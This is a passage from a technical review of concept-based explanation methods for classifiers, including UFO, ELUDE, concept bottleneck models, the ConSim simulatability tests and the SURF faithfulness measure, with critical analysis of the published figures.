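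The median was 7.6% for the Broden attributes and 37.5% for the scene classes. The difference was larger for birds, with 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

These figures reflect precision, which depends on how common an attribute is, so they are not the shares of beds or wings recognised. If an attribute appears in 1 in 365 images, a detector that finds a share t of those images and raises false alarms on a share f of the rest has a precision of t/(t + 364f). A detector that finds 80% of beds with 5% false alarms would therefore have a precision of about 4%, compared with 94% in a collection where half the photographs contain beds. A random ranking would score about 0.3% on the scene measure, so the median attribute is well above chance. In the same paper, linear classifiers on the features of the Places365 network reached an average AUC of 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal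 for 32 fairly common attributes. The features carry a good deal of information about attributes, but usually not enough to reconstruct the labels.

The pattern also holds for the attributes that explanations use. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up the five attributes with the largest weights in Interpretable Basis Decomposition. Of these 50 attributes, 36 were harder to learn than the scene they helped to explain. The bathroom class scored 43.3%, and its attributes ranged from 9.6% for screen door to 39.9% for toilet, with shower at 18.8%. The art gallery class scored 27.4%, compared with 10.5% for painting and 0.7% for sculpture. Only one of its five attributes, "binder", was easier to learn than the class, at 42.6%.

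Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that such explanations may be incorrect. They argue that explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes the network first learns to detect beds and then uses them to recognise bedrooms, which is implausible if beds are harder to learn than bedrooms. They call learnability a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation, and advise using only attributes easier to learn than the class.

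The experiment is less direct evidence about the explained network than this suggests, because the attribute classifiers are not part of that network. They used ImageNet features instead of the scene network's own, but the researchers repeated the test with features from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, which largely resolves this concern. A more serious problem is that the comparison favours the classes. A whole network was trained to recognise them, whereas each attribute got a single linear layer and, in some cases, little more than ten positive images. The classifiers also used only the last layer of features. A network could detect taps and tiles in an earlier layer, combine them into evidence for "bathroom", and keep little trace of the taps in the last layer.

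A network may still use an attribute that is harder to learn than the class, because weak cues can be combined. If fifteen independent cues each point to the right class 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 95% of the time, so the class is easier to get right than any of the cues. The model in the derivation above relied entirely on its bed estimate, and that estimate was wrong about one photograph in five. That beds are hard to learn is therefore only weak evidence that the network ignores them. It is much better evidence that the final layer receives nothing equivalent to the annotator's 1 or 0, and that mismatch alone is enough to distort the weights of a rule fitted to labels.

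### Three encodings in UFO

With *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues turned the source of the attribute values into a setting of the explanation method. The explanation keeps the network's features but replaces its final layer with two linear steps. The first, h_conc, turns the features into a score for each attribute, and the second, h_pred, turns the scores of K selected attributes into class scores. The method chooses both steps and the K attributes to minimise

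λ₁ L_mimic + λ₂ L_align.

L_align measures how far the attribute estimates are from the annotators' labels, and L_mimic measures how far the explanation's outputs are from the model's. The method gradually increases a penalty on the attributes with the smallest weights until only K remain.

The encoding determines what h_pred receives. With raw scores, it receives the output of h_conc unchanged, which can be any number. With probabilities, the method first maps each score to the range from 0 to 1. With labels, the method discards the estimates and gives h_pred the annotators' ones and zeros, so the features no longer enter L_mimic. Ramaswamy and colleagues rank labels as the most understandable and raw scores as the least, arguing that people find it easier to reason about whether a bed is present than about a bed with probability 0.74.

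They also distinguish three levels of fidelity. The strictest requires the explanation to match all the model's class scores on every possible image, which they do not attempt because it cannot be computed. The middle level requires it to match all the scores on the probe images, measured by squared error. The weakest requires it only to predict the model's output class, measured by cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

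The test used ADE20k and three versions of the Places365 network. The first version distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes, the second distinguished 16 groups of scenes, and the third distinguished all 365 scenes. Explanations had 16 attributes for the first version and 32 for the others. The table gives the average distance between the explanation's class scores and the model's for the first two versions. Lower values mean a closer match.

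| Attribute values | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to all scores | Indoor/outdoor, fitted to output class | 16 groups, fitted to all scores | 16 groups, fitted to output class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4.20 | 7.13 | 2.95 | 12.59 |
| Probabilities | 6.79 | 5.00 | 2.54 | 7.81 |
| Raw scores | 0.93 | 15.08 | 1.26 | 9.81 |

For the 365-scene network, the explanation covered only the 20 scenes most common in the probe dataset. Replacing labels with raw scores reduced the distance from 4.12 to 2.20 in the fit to all scores, and from 60.43 to 23.80 in the fit to the output class.

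Ramaswamy and colleagues read these results as a trade-off in which more understandable explanations match the model less well. This holds when the explanation is fitted to all the class scores and raw scores are compared with labels. Raw scores cut the distance by roughly half or more in each network. The rest of the table fits the trade-off less well. Probabilities did worse than labels in one column. In the fits to the output class, raw scores gave the largest distance for indoor and outdoor scenes, and probabilities beat raw scores for the 16 groups.

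The measure probably causes part of the disorder. When an explanation is fitted only to the model's output class, doubling all its scores doesn't change which is highest, so its scores can be far from the model's even if it predicts the model's class every time. For those explanations, the share of images on which the two classes match would be a fairer measure. The distances also can't be compared between networks, because they depend on the number of classes and the scale of the scores. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so most of the distances in the table must involve unnormalised scores.

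The attributes changed even more than the distances. With the explanation fitted to all the scores, the three attributes with the largest weights for "bedroom" were bed, building (with a negative weight) and pillow from labels; wardrobe, pitcher and flag from raw scores; and bulletin board, counter and footbridge from probabilities. Two settings shared a median of one of their top ten attributes for a class in the 365-scene and 16-group networks, and two for indoor and outdoor scenes.

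Some of this disagreement comes from how the attributes were selected. Before fitting, the researchers removed attributes that were strongly correlated with others. They did this separately for each encoding, since estimates can be correlated when labels are not. The three explanations of "bedroom" were therefore built from different sets of attributes. In the published lists, "bed" is among the top three attributes only when labels are used. It may have been removed from the other sets because its scores were similar to another attribute's.

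The encoding also affects which attributes are useful to a rule. Explanations from labels tended to use attributes that were more frequent, larger in the image and easier to learn. A yes/no label that is 1 in only 20 photographs hardly varies, so it can do little to reduce the loss, whereas a raw score for the same attribute takes a different value in every photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues add that raw scores are open to leakage, since they can also carry information about unlabelled attributes. Their tuning could allow this because it did not reward estimates for agreeing with the labels. They fixed λ₁ at 1, tried values of λ₂ from 0.005 to 1, and kept the one whose explanation best matched the model.

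### The case for labels and the case for estimates

The main advantage of labels is that a person can check them. Anyone can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a bed, and "contains a bed" means the same thing for every classifier. A reader can't check a raw score of 2.3 for "bed" this way. If a list attributes a "bedroom" output to a high bed score and the photograph shows a sofa, the reader may suspect an error in the network, an error in the extra layer that computed the score, or a score that came to measure something other than beds during fitting.

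Labels can also reveal failures that can't be seen from estimates alone. In the coat-covered room, the network's bed estimate is low, so a rule based on estimates would correctly predict that the network does not output "bedroom". The reader would learn that a low bed score goes with a low bedroom score, but would have to compare the estimate with the label to learn that the network failed to detect a bed.

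The argument for estimates is that a model can respond only to what it computes from the pixels. If the aim is to reproduce the model's output, a value estimated from its features is therefore a better input than a human label. The derivation shows how much using the label can reduce fidelity when the two differ. Estimates are also available for new images.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, claim that simplifying an explanation for readers inevitably makes it less faithful. This is true of changes that only remove information. A rule that uses only eight of the original 32 estimates, or rounds the estimates to 0 and 1, cannot fit the probe images better than the best rule that uses all 32 unrounded estimates. But replacing estimates with an annotator's labels may add relevant information that the estimates lack. If the network responds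 to pillows and the linear layer estimates pillows badly, the pillow label could be the better input. That may be why labels did better than probabilities in one column of the UFO table.

Explanations from estimates need not be as strange as "pitcher" and "flag". Interpretable Basis Decomposition allows only positive weights, and its list for "bedroom" begins with headboard, pillow and eiderdown. The closest version of UFO without that restriction produced a list beginning with grandstand, coffee maker and doorframe. A negative weight on "grandstand" may well help predict the output, since bedrooms don't have grandstands, but few readers would consider that a reason for labelling a scene "bedroom".

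A researcher who has both annotators' labels and the model's estimates can use them to locate an error. Suppose the model's bed estimate for the coat-covered room is 0.2 and its output again equals that estimate. The rule fitted to labels predicts 0.68, while the rule fitted to estimates correctly predicts 0.2. The rule fitted to labels is wrong because the network did not detect the bed. If the rule fitted to estimates had also been far off, the cause would be its weights or an attribute missing from the list.

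### When readers supply the values

A person who uses an attribute list on a new photograph usually has neither the annotators' labels nor the model's estimates, so they have to look at the picture and decide whether it contains, for example, a cushion. Their answers are a third set of values, and the rule was not fitted to those either.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in *Overlooked Factors* with 125 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a photograph and a list of 8, 16 or 32 attributes, and marked each attribute as present or absent. As they did so, the page calculated scores for four classes using rules fitted to labels. Participants then chose the class they thought the model had output. Instead of attributes, a separate group saw ten example photographs that the model had assigned to each class.

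The researchers used only photographs for which the rule, applied to the annotators' labels, gave the model's output class the highest score. According to the supplement, a participant who marked every attribute as the annotators had was therefore certain to get the right class. The attributes that participants actually marked gave that class the highest score in only 64.8% of cases with 8 attributes, 63.2% with 16 and 63.6% with 32. The shortfall of 35 to 37 points from 100% comes entirely from differences between the participants' and the annotators' labels.

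For example, on the bedroom list, a photograph with a bed, a windowpane, a cushion and a chair scores 4.6 for "bedroom". A participant who overlooks the chair gets 5.4, and one who overlooks the windowpane gets 3.8. Either error matters only if another class's score falls between the correct score and the mistaken one, but with 32 attributes and four classes, a small error has many opportunities to change the order.

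Participants marked a smaller share of the attributes present in a photograph as the list grew. This share, called recall, was 71.7% with 8 attributes, 61.0% with 16 and 56.8% with 32. The median time per photograph rose from 17.4 to 27.5 to 46.2 seconds. Recall may have fallen because of fatigue or haste, or because longer lists contain harder attributes, since a sparse rule starts with the most useful ones, which in UFO tended to be large and frequent. Recall does not count absent attributes that participants marked as present, although these errors change the scores just as much.

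The group with example photographs chose the model's class in 60.0% of cases and took only 11.6 seconds per photograph. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that attribute lists offer "little to no advantage" over examples, but the study is too small to be sure of that. The 8-attribute and example groups had 25 participants each, with standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points respectively. If these describe the variation between participants, the 8-attribute group's lead of 4.8 points has a standard error of about 7.7, and the data are compatible with anything from a 10-point disadvantage to a 20-point advantage for the list. There is better support for the drop in recall when the list grows from 8 to 32 attributes, which is about 15 points with a standard error of 6.6.

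The 64.8% also makes the list look better than it would outside the study, where readers will see some photographs on which the rule disagrees with the model even when every attribute value is right. On those photographs, a careful reader will choose the wrong class.

In the second part of the study, participants saw how many of the model's outputs the rules matched with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 attributes, and chose the length they preferred. Most of them (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 attributes. That limit comes from people's preferences and, to some extent, from the fall in recall, since the match with the model barely changed between 8 and 32. The participants reported little knowledge of machine learning, and the researchers note that a developer looking for a fault in a model might accept a longer list.

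### Later tests with people and with language models

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output from an explanation. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tests this for text classifiers, using attributes discovered by a method rather than labelled by people. Participants read 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles, and first classified them without help. They then received one method's explanation, which showed how much each attribute contributed to the comparison between classes, and used it to predict the model's output. They also recorded their confidence and rated how understandable, plausible and helpful the explanation was.

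Two features of this design make a high score hard to interpret. First, the researchers chose texts on which every method was between 80% and 90% accurate, so a participant who ignored the explanations and classified every text correctly would match the model 80% to 90% of the time. Second, if participants can see how much each attribute contributed to the output, they may be able to predict it just by noticing which class has the larger total.

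In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) rule out the second problem by separating learning from testing. A person or program first receives a description of the task, with or without a general explanation of the model. They then see examples with the model's outputs and, optionally, an explanation of each. Finally, they predict the model's outputs for new texts without seeing explanations, which could give the answer away. The score is the share of these predictions that match the model's outputs.

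Most researchers cannot afford enough participants to compare many explanation methods this way, and results with people are sensitive to superficial details of presentation. ConSim therefore uses language models instead of people. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. The paper presents this as an approximation that could justify later studies with people, not as a replacement for them.

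The approximation has a serious weakness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the ConSim experiments with other language models and found that these could often predict a classifier's output without any explanation. Given only a task description and the class names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The test texts were chosen so that the classifier misclassified half of them. Always giving the true class would therefore score 0.5, and a score of 0.7 requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Some of the same texts apparently mislead both the language models and the classifier.

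Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly, and the quality of the explanation seemed to matter less than one would expect. In one test, the classifier used short biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One method described an attribute that counted towards "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another described an attribute that counted against it with "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor". Both had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most in a dataset of emotions with easily confused classes such as anger and annoyance, where the language models did worse on their own.

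To guard against this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names with neutral ones such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tested this safeguard with a deliberately useless explanation whose only attribute for each class is the class's name. It explains the output "surgeon" by the attribute "surgeon". With neutral class names, this explanation scored higher than every real method, because it revealed which class was which, and the language models could then classify the texts themselves. The researchers recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing on a larger share of the classifier's errors.

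People can take the same shortcut. Someone who recognises the scene in a photograph can name it without using a list of attributes or examples, and will often match the model's prediction because the model is often right. In *Overlooked Factors*, this could not affect the scores for attribute lists, because Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the class from the attributes that participants had marked, but it could affect the 60.0% score for example photographs, where participants chose the class themselves.

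## Fitting the sparse rule and measuring what it misses

The rule's weights depend on the photographs used to fit it, even after a researcher has chosen annotators' labels as the input and the model's output as the target. A regression measures how attributes and outputs vary together in one collection of images, and that relationship may differ in another collection.

### One classifier on two probe datasets

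In *Overlooked Factors*, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the L1 rule to the same Places365 scene classifier twice, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, which has 10,103 images. The "corn field" list included "dog" only on Pascal, and other lists changed too. For "hockey arena", the attributes with the largest weights were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard on ADE20k, but plaything and road on Pascal. Both lists for "bedroom" included bed, but the ADE20k list also had cup, tapestry, lamp and blind, while the Pascal list had frame, wood, sofa and bedclothes.

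The weights can change like this even if the network treats dogs the same way in both datasets. Suppose the network outputs "corn field" whenever it detects rows of crops, which nobody has labelled. In one dataset, 30% of the photographs with a dog show crops, compared with 10% of those without a dog. A least-squares rule with "dog" as its only attribute then gives it a weight of 0.2. In the other dataset, 10% of photographs show crops whether or not there is a dog, so the weight is zero.

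The L1 penalty adds a second effect, which depends on how common the attribute is. Start with a rule that contains only a constant. As an attribute's weight moves away from zero, the average logistic loss initially falls at a rate equal to the size of the covariance between the label and the output. For a yes/no label,

Cov(A, ŷ) = p(1 − p)D,

where p is the share of photographs with the attribute and D is how much more often the model outputs the class when the attribute is present. With dogs in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images, the covariance is about 0.106D on Pascal and 0.005D on ADE20k. With the same D, the covariance is 21 times larger on Pascal, and a penalty that excludes "dog" on ADE20k could admit it on Pascal. Rescaling all the attributes to the same variance would reduce the ratio to about 4.6.

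Methods that name parts of the network also gave different results on the two datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined 123 hidden units with Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method for matching units to attributes. The names were very different for 60 of them. One unit was named "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal.

TCAV represents an attribute by a direction in the feature space. The researchers compared the directions for 32 attributes across the two datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, although the directions separated images with and without the attribute well on both datasets. This figure exaggerates the disagreement if features are redundant. For example, if two features always rise and fall together, a classifier that uses only the first gives the same scores as one that uses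 only the second, but their directions are perpendicular. Comparing directions fitted on two halves of the same dataset would provide a baseline.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise researchers to choose a probe dataset similar to the model's training data. That is sensible for finding out what the model learned. But to predict how the model will behave in use, researchers need photographs like the ones it will receive, which may not resemble the training data.

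### How ELUDE works

ELUDE, published in 2022, adds unnamed features to a sparse rule fitted to labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied it to the same three versions of the Places365 classifier that they later used for UFO: indoor and outdoor, 16 groups, and all 365 scenes. They split ADE20k into 11,839 images for fitting, 3,947 for choosing settings and 3,947 for testing. For the two grouped versions, they used the 112 objects and parts that appear in at least 150 of the fitting images.

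They first fitted the L1 rule with a cross-entropy loss, which gave a table W_A with one weight for each pair of attribute and class. The target ŷᵢ was the class the model predicted, not its full set of scores. To choose λ, they plotted fidelity against the number of non-zero weights and picked the point after which extra weights added little fidelity.

Next they measured the fidelity ceiling, which is what this kind of fit can recover from this dataset. The name is slightly misleading, because the new linear layer receives the same features as the network's original final layer, which would reproduce every output if followed by the same grouping. The new layer does worse because it has to learn thousands of weights from the probe images and because a single linear score per group may be too simple. The ceiling could rise with more photographs.

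Finally, they kept W_A fixed and added a second linear part, which uses the feature vector f(x), to minimise

Σᵢ CrossEntropy(ŷᵢ, W_Aᵀ A(xᵢ) + Vᵀ U f(xᵢ)).

U reduces the several hundred features to r weighted sums, and V turns those sums into class scores. When the rank r is small, an analyst has only a few weighted sums to inspect.

Fitting the labels first prevents the network's features from replacing them. If both parts were fitted together without a limit on rank, the best solution would copy the network's final layer into the second part and set every attribute weight to zero, because the features already determine the output. A limit on rank makes an exact copy harder, but the features would still replace labels wherever they predicted the output better.

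Fitting the labels first also credits them with all the variance they share with the features. In the earlier example, where the model's score equals its own bed estimate, the bed label explains 36% of the variance. If the label is fitted first, the features explain the other 64%, but if the features are fitted first, they explain all the variance and the label adds nothing. ELUDE's first figure is therefore the fidelity a sparse rule can reach from labels alone, not the share of the model's computation that depends on those attributes.

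To choose r, Ramaswamy and colleagues found the smallest rank at which features alone could match the model, then subtracted the number of attributes in the rule. For the 16 groups, this gave 32 − 29 = 3. The calculation is questionable because a linear layer with 16 outputs has a rank of at most 16 and cannot need 32 directions. The extra directions may have made training easier. The researchers also looked at how fidelity rose with r, and settled on 8.

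### Fidelity on scenes

Six attributes were almost enough to explain the model's choice between indoor and outdoor. The weights towards "outdoor" were sky +2.14, floor −1.59, tree +1.44, wall −1.32, building +0.87 and ceiling −0.61. Without the constant, a room with a floor, walls and a ceiling scores −3.52, and sky visible through a window raises this to −1.38. With 16 groups, labels alone gave much lower fidelity.

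| Explanation | Indoor/outdoor | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 95.7% (6 attributes) | 46.2% (29 attributes) |
| Labels and 8 feature directions | not needed | over 75% |
| Fidelity ceiling | 97.7% | 78.0% |

Compared with the ceiling, 46.2% looks like more than half of what was possible. But part of that score may come from always giving a common answer. If a constant guess has fidelity b, the rule has fidelity φ and the ceiling is c, then the share of the possible improvement that the rule achieves is

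(φ − b) / (c − b).

For indoor and outdoor scenes, this share is about 96% if b is 50% and 93% if b is 70%, so the baseline hardly matters. It matters much more for the 16 groups. ADE20k has many home and hotel scenes, and the rule reproduced 99.0% of the model's "home or hotel" outputs. Since the rule reproduced only 46.2% of all outputs, this group makes up at most 46.7% of them. The rule achieves 45% of the possible improvement over a constant guess if the group makes up 20% of outputs, but only 16% if it makes up 40%.

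The rule reproduced 93.5% of the model's "commercial buildings or towns" outputs, 40.2% for forests and fields, 14.2% for workplaces, and none for seven of the 16 groups. Averaging the published rates with each group weighted equally gives 20.9%. A constant guess would average 6.25%, since it would be right for one group and wrong for the other 15. The labels clearly carry information about the model's output, but the overall figure of 46.2% obscures how much the rule's success varies between groups.

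The penalty probably contributed to the zeros. For the 16 groups, it added 100 to the total loss for each unit of weight, or 0.0084 per fitting image. By the covariance condition above, an attribute can be the first to enter a group's rule only if its covariance with the output exceeds 0.0084 in absolute value. If a group makes up 5% of the outputs, an attribute that appears in 150 images would meet this condition only if at least 72% of those images were in the group. Sky would meet it easily if it appeared in 40% of the photographs and never in that group, because its covariance would be −0.02.

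This favours common background attributes over rarer objects that might identify a group. For "indoor sports or leisure", only sky had a non-zero weight, so the group's score could take just two values, and neither was ever the highest of the 16. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the lists still highlight important attributes for groups with low rates. The negative weight on sky correctly marks the group as indoors, but a rule that never outputs the group cannot explain why the model chooses it. A weaker penalty might help with the rare groups even if it barely changed overall fidelity.

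Adding four feature directions to the labels raised fidelity above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%, close to the ceiling. A linear layer with 16 classes needs at most 15 directions, because adding the same number to every class score doesn't change the prediction. Eight is about half of that maximum, so the simplification is smaller than a reduction from several hundred features to eight suggests.

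Ramaswamy and colleagues interpreted the added directions by looking at the photographs with the most extreme values on each. Some directions seemed to correspond to castle-like buildings, people eating, or golf courses. The researchers suggest labelling such attributes and adding them to the rule, and warn developers against calling a model interpretable just because the unnamed remainder has few directions. They also used heatmaps to measure how much the image regions that most affected the output overlapped with annotated objects. The overlap averaged 8.8% for the full model and 6.5% for the unnamed part. This is consistent with the unnamed part relying more on context outside the labelled objects, but the difference is small.

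### The comparison with Interpretable Basis Decomposition

For the ungrouped version with 365 scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared ELUDE with Interpretable Basis Decomposition, using the same 660 attributes for both. Unlike ELUDE, Interpretable Basis Decomposition allows only positive weights, works with features before the network averages them over the whole image, and leaves a remainder that is not limited to a few directions.

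The two methods' published lists of important attributes show only modest agreement, although the researchers conclude that they tend to agree. For six randomly chosen scenes with six attributes each, the methods share 8 attributes out of 36. Both lists for an indoor cinema include silver screen, stage and seat, but the lists for "jail cell" share only grille door. Perfect agreement was impossible wherever ELUDE listed an attribute that counts against the scene, but that does not explain cases like "embassy", where the lists share nothing. ELUDE lists building and stairway for that scene, while the other method lists balcony and streetlight.

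The comparison covered the attribute lists but not fidelity, so it does not show which method describes the classifier better. ELUDE's results were weaker at this level of detail. Of the 121 scenes that the model predicted more than 25 times on ADE20k, there were 46 for which labels alone never reproduced the model's prediction. Adding 32 feature directions raised overall fidelity above 65%, and using 64 raised it above 70%.

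### How the bird labels were made

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to a concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had trained on photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB). A rule using attribute labels alone reproduced only 29.4% of the model's outputs, even though the model itself works with named attributes. For a standard ResNet18 also trained on CUB, labels alone reproduced 26.6%.

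CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 312 yes/no attributes. Koh and colleagues explain that a single crowdworker, who was not a bird expert, supplied each label. One worker might mark a belly as red where another would mark it as rufous, a reddish brown. To reduce this noise, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", they gave that label to every crow photograph. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least 10 species had after the vote.

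All photographs of a species have the same labels, so a crow with its wings hidden is still labelled "black wing", and males and females share labels even if they look different. Koh and colleagues acknowledge these exceptions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe their labels as annotated for each image and do not mention a vote within species. Like Koh and colleagues, they have 112 attributes, but they say they removed those that occurred in fewer than 10 images, whereas Koh and colleagues counted species. The matching total suggests that both groups used the same list. But the ELUDE rule probably used the original labels for each photograph, while the bottleneck was trained on the species labels.

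The low fidelity, 29.4%, supports this reading. If every photograph of a species had the same labels, and few species shared an identical set, a rule could recognise the species from its labels. The rule's fidelity would then be close to the bottleneck's accuracy, which was between 76% and 80% in the versions that Koh and colleagues tested, and the measured score would be surprisingly low.

### Why labels reproduce so few of the bottleneck's outputs

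This model's class layer receives only 112 scores, one for each attribute, so attributes missing from the list cannot enter as separate inputs. ELUDE's second part uses these same scores as its features, and adding eight weighted sums of them to the labels raised fidelity from 29.4% to over 80%. The gain must therefore come from differences between the labels and the model's scores for the same attributes, although a score for "black wing" may also reflect other things in the photograph.

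Labels and scores differ partly because scores are continuous, so they can distinguish a clearly black wing from a doubtful one. Ramaswamy and colleagues favour this explanation, and cite a loss of accuracy when the bottleneck's scores passed through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Koh and colleagues found that the sigmoid raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4%, but suspected that it had merely made training harder. A sigmoid also does not round scores to 0 or 1, and an increase of 2.5 points is weak evidence that continuous scores explain a gap of more than 50. A better test would be to round the scores, refit the rule to them and measure its fidelity.

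Noise in the image labels could account for much more. If each of a photograph's 112 labels agreed with the species label 90% of the time, the average photograph would have about 11 disagreements, and similar species may differ in only a few attributes. The result for the standard ResNet18 also points to the labels as a cause. That network was not trained on attributes, yet labels reproduced its outputs almost as often as the bottleneck's.

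The small number of photographs could make the noise more harmful, because a regression needs more examples when its inputs are noisy. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted the explanation on 60% of CUB's 5,794 test images, or about 17 per species. A rule for 200 species and 112 attributes has 22,400 possible weights. The small sample alone cannot explain the result, because the same photographs were enough to reach 80% once the model's scores were available.

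Fitting a rule to predict the true species from the same image labels would help separate these causes. If that rule were also right only about 30% of the time, the main problem would be that the labels do not identify the birds. Switching to species labels would probably raise fidelity, but it would not show that the model uses the attributes, because those labels would effectively identify the species in the photograph.

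For each species, Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared the ten attributes with the largest weights in the explanation with the ten that have the largest weights in the bottleneck's own class layer. On average, two matched, compared with 0.9 for two random sets of ten from the 112 attributes. This low overlap raises doubt about the explanation's choice of attributes, but it does not prove the explanation wrong, because correlated attributes and differences in the scale of the scores can change such rankings.

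The explanations of the two networks were much more alike. The researchers counted how often each attribute was among the top ten for a species, and listed the ten most frequent attributes for each network. The two lists shared nine attributes, including "buff eye" and "orange bill". These lists summarise all 200 species, so they can't be compared directly with the overlap for each species. But they suggest that the explanations depend heavily on the species and the labels, whichever network the researchers explain.

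Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck relies more on attributes than the standard network does, because rules based on the labels reproduced 29.4% of the bottleneck's outputs and 26.6% of the standard network's. If these figures came from independent samples of about 1,160 test photographs each, the difference of 2.8 points would have a standard error of about 1.9, so it would be only 1.5 standard errors from zero. A paired comparison could be more precise if both rules were scored on the same photographs. The networks also differ in architecture and perhaps in accuracy, and the labels would match the more accurate network more often even if neither network used the attributes.

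Their other evidence is that the bottleneck needed eight added directions to exceed 80% fidelity, while the standard network needed 32. This difference is also hard to interpret, because the bottleneck's 112 features, unlike the standard network's, were trained to follow labels shared by whole species.

All of these results come from small networks. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same kind of label rule again in *Overlooked Factors*, but they studied probe datasets and readers and did not repeat the fidelity measurements. A larger network's attribute estimates may be closer to the labels, but the network may also use more information that no annotator has labelled.

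### SURF and attributes without labels

One way to avoid the mismatch between labels and estimates is to look for attributes in the network's own features. Several methods find directions in the feature space without annotations, often by grouping similar image patches, and score each direction's importance for each class. An analyst then looks at images with high values on a direction and decides what it represents.

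Kumar and Ahuja found that developers of such methods had each measured faithfulness differently. Some deleted the most important attributes and measured the damage to the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja consider this unreliable because it is unclear how to remove an attribute cleanly. Others used a surrogate to turn the explanation back into an output. ICE, for example, reconstructs the features from the attribute values and passes them through the network's final layer. ConceptSHAP trains an additional network of about a million parameters to do the reconstruction. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores that the reader sees.

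Their own measure, SURF, uses only a weighted sum. For class c, the surrogate computes

score_c = Σₖ α_{c,k} z_{c,k}(x),

where z_{c,k}(x) is the value of attribute k computed from the image's features and α_{c,k} is its importance. SURF fits no new weights. Kumar and Ahuja argue that a surrogate should be as simple as possible because it stands for the mental calculation a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

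SURF compares the surrogate with the model over all classes using two errors. The first is the average absolute difference between class scores, before they are converted to probabilities. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the probability error is 0.2. Using both helps because scores have no fixed scale, while the probability error largely ignores classes to which the model gives low probability.

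To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made explanations whose relative quality they knew. The perfect explanation took its directions and importances from the directions and lengths of the weight vectors in the final layer of a ResNet-50 trained to classify objects in Caltech-101. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the directions too. The table gives the probability error for each surrogate. ConceptSHAP's surrogate was trained on cross-entropy.

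| Explanation | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.862 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.882 | 0.125 | 0.883 |

ICE's surrogate does not use the importances, so it could not detect that they were random. ConceptSHAP's surrogate scored the completely random explanation best because its additional network learned to recover the model's outputs from random directions. Its poor score on the perfect explanation may be due to failed training, since that explanation contains everything needed to compute the outputs. SURF ranked the three explanations correctly, but it had an advantage in this test because its surrogate has the same form as the final layer that supplied the perfect explanation.

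The main benchmark covered seven methods with five directions or groups of directions per class. The class match in the table is the fidelity defined earlier, and the rank correlation measures how well the surrogate reproduced the model's ordering of all the classes.

| Method | Probability error | Class match | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
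| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the model. The sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites features as a combination of a few directions from a large set, was the best. On a different task, estimating a person's age from a photograph, its surrogate's estimates differed from the model's by 3.67 years on average, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO.

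Five of the seven methods matched the model's class more than 90% of the time, but their probability errors ranged from 0.195 to 0.878. ELUDE's fidelity scores count only matching classes, so they could miss such errors. But the probability error can make an explanation look worse than it is. If a surrogate's scores are in the right order but much too small, it gives all the classes nearly equal probabilities. With about a hundred classes and a model that gives its top class a probability of 0.89, the error would be about 0.88, close to CRAFT's result.

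Some methods produce importance scores to rank attributes, not to serve as weights in a sum, so we should expect a scale error. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would correct the overall scale without changing their order. However, the rank correlations are low, which shows that the methods also put most of the other classes in the wrong order, and rescaling would not fix this.

Kumar and Ahuja suggest that many of the errors arise because most methods find a class's directions using only images of that class. A direction that describes differences among photographs of chairs may have arbitrary values on photographs of aeroplanes, but the surrogate must also score those photographs for "chair". Some methods also leave part of the features in a remainder that the explanation cannot show to readers. Only MCD and HU-MCD, which represent each attribute with a group of directions instead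 of one, improved steadily as the number of attributes grew, and their gains soon levelled off.

SURF applies only to the network's final layer and does not test whether a reader can understand the attributes. The perfect explanation in its own test consists of the final layer's unnamed weights, so Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of interpretability.

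## Letting predicted attributes make the decision

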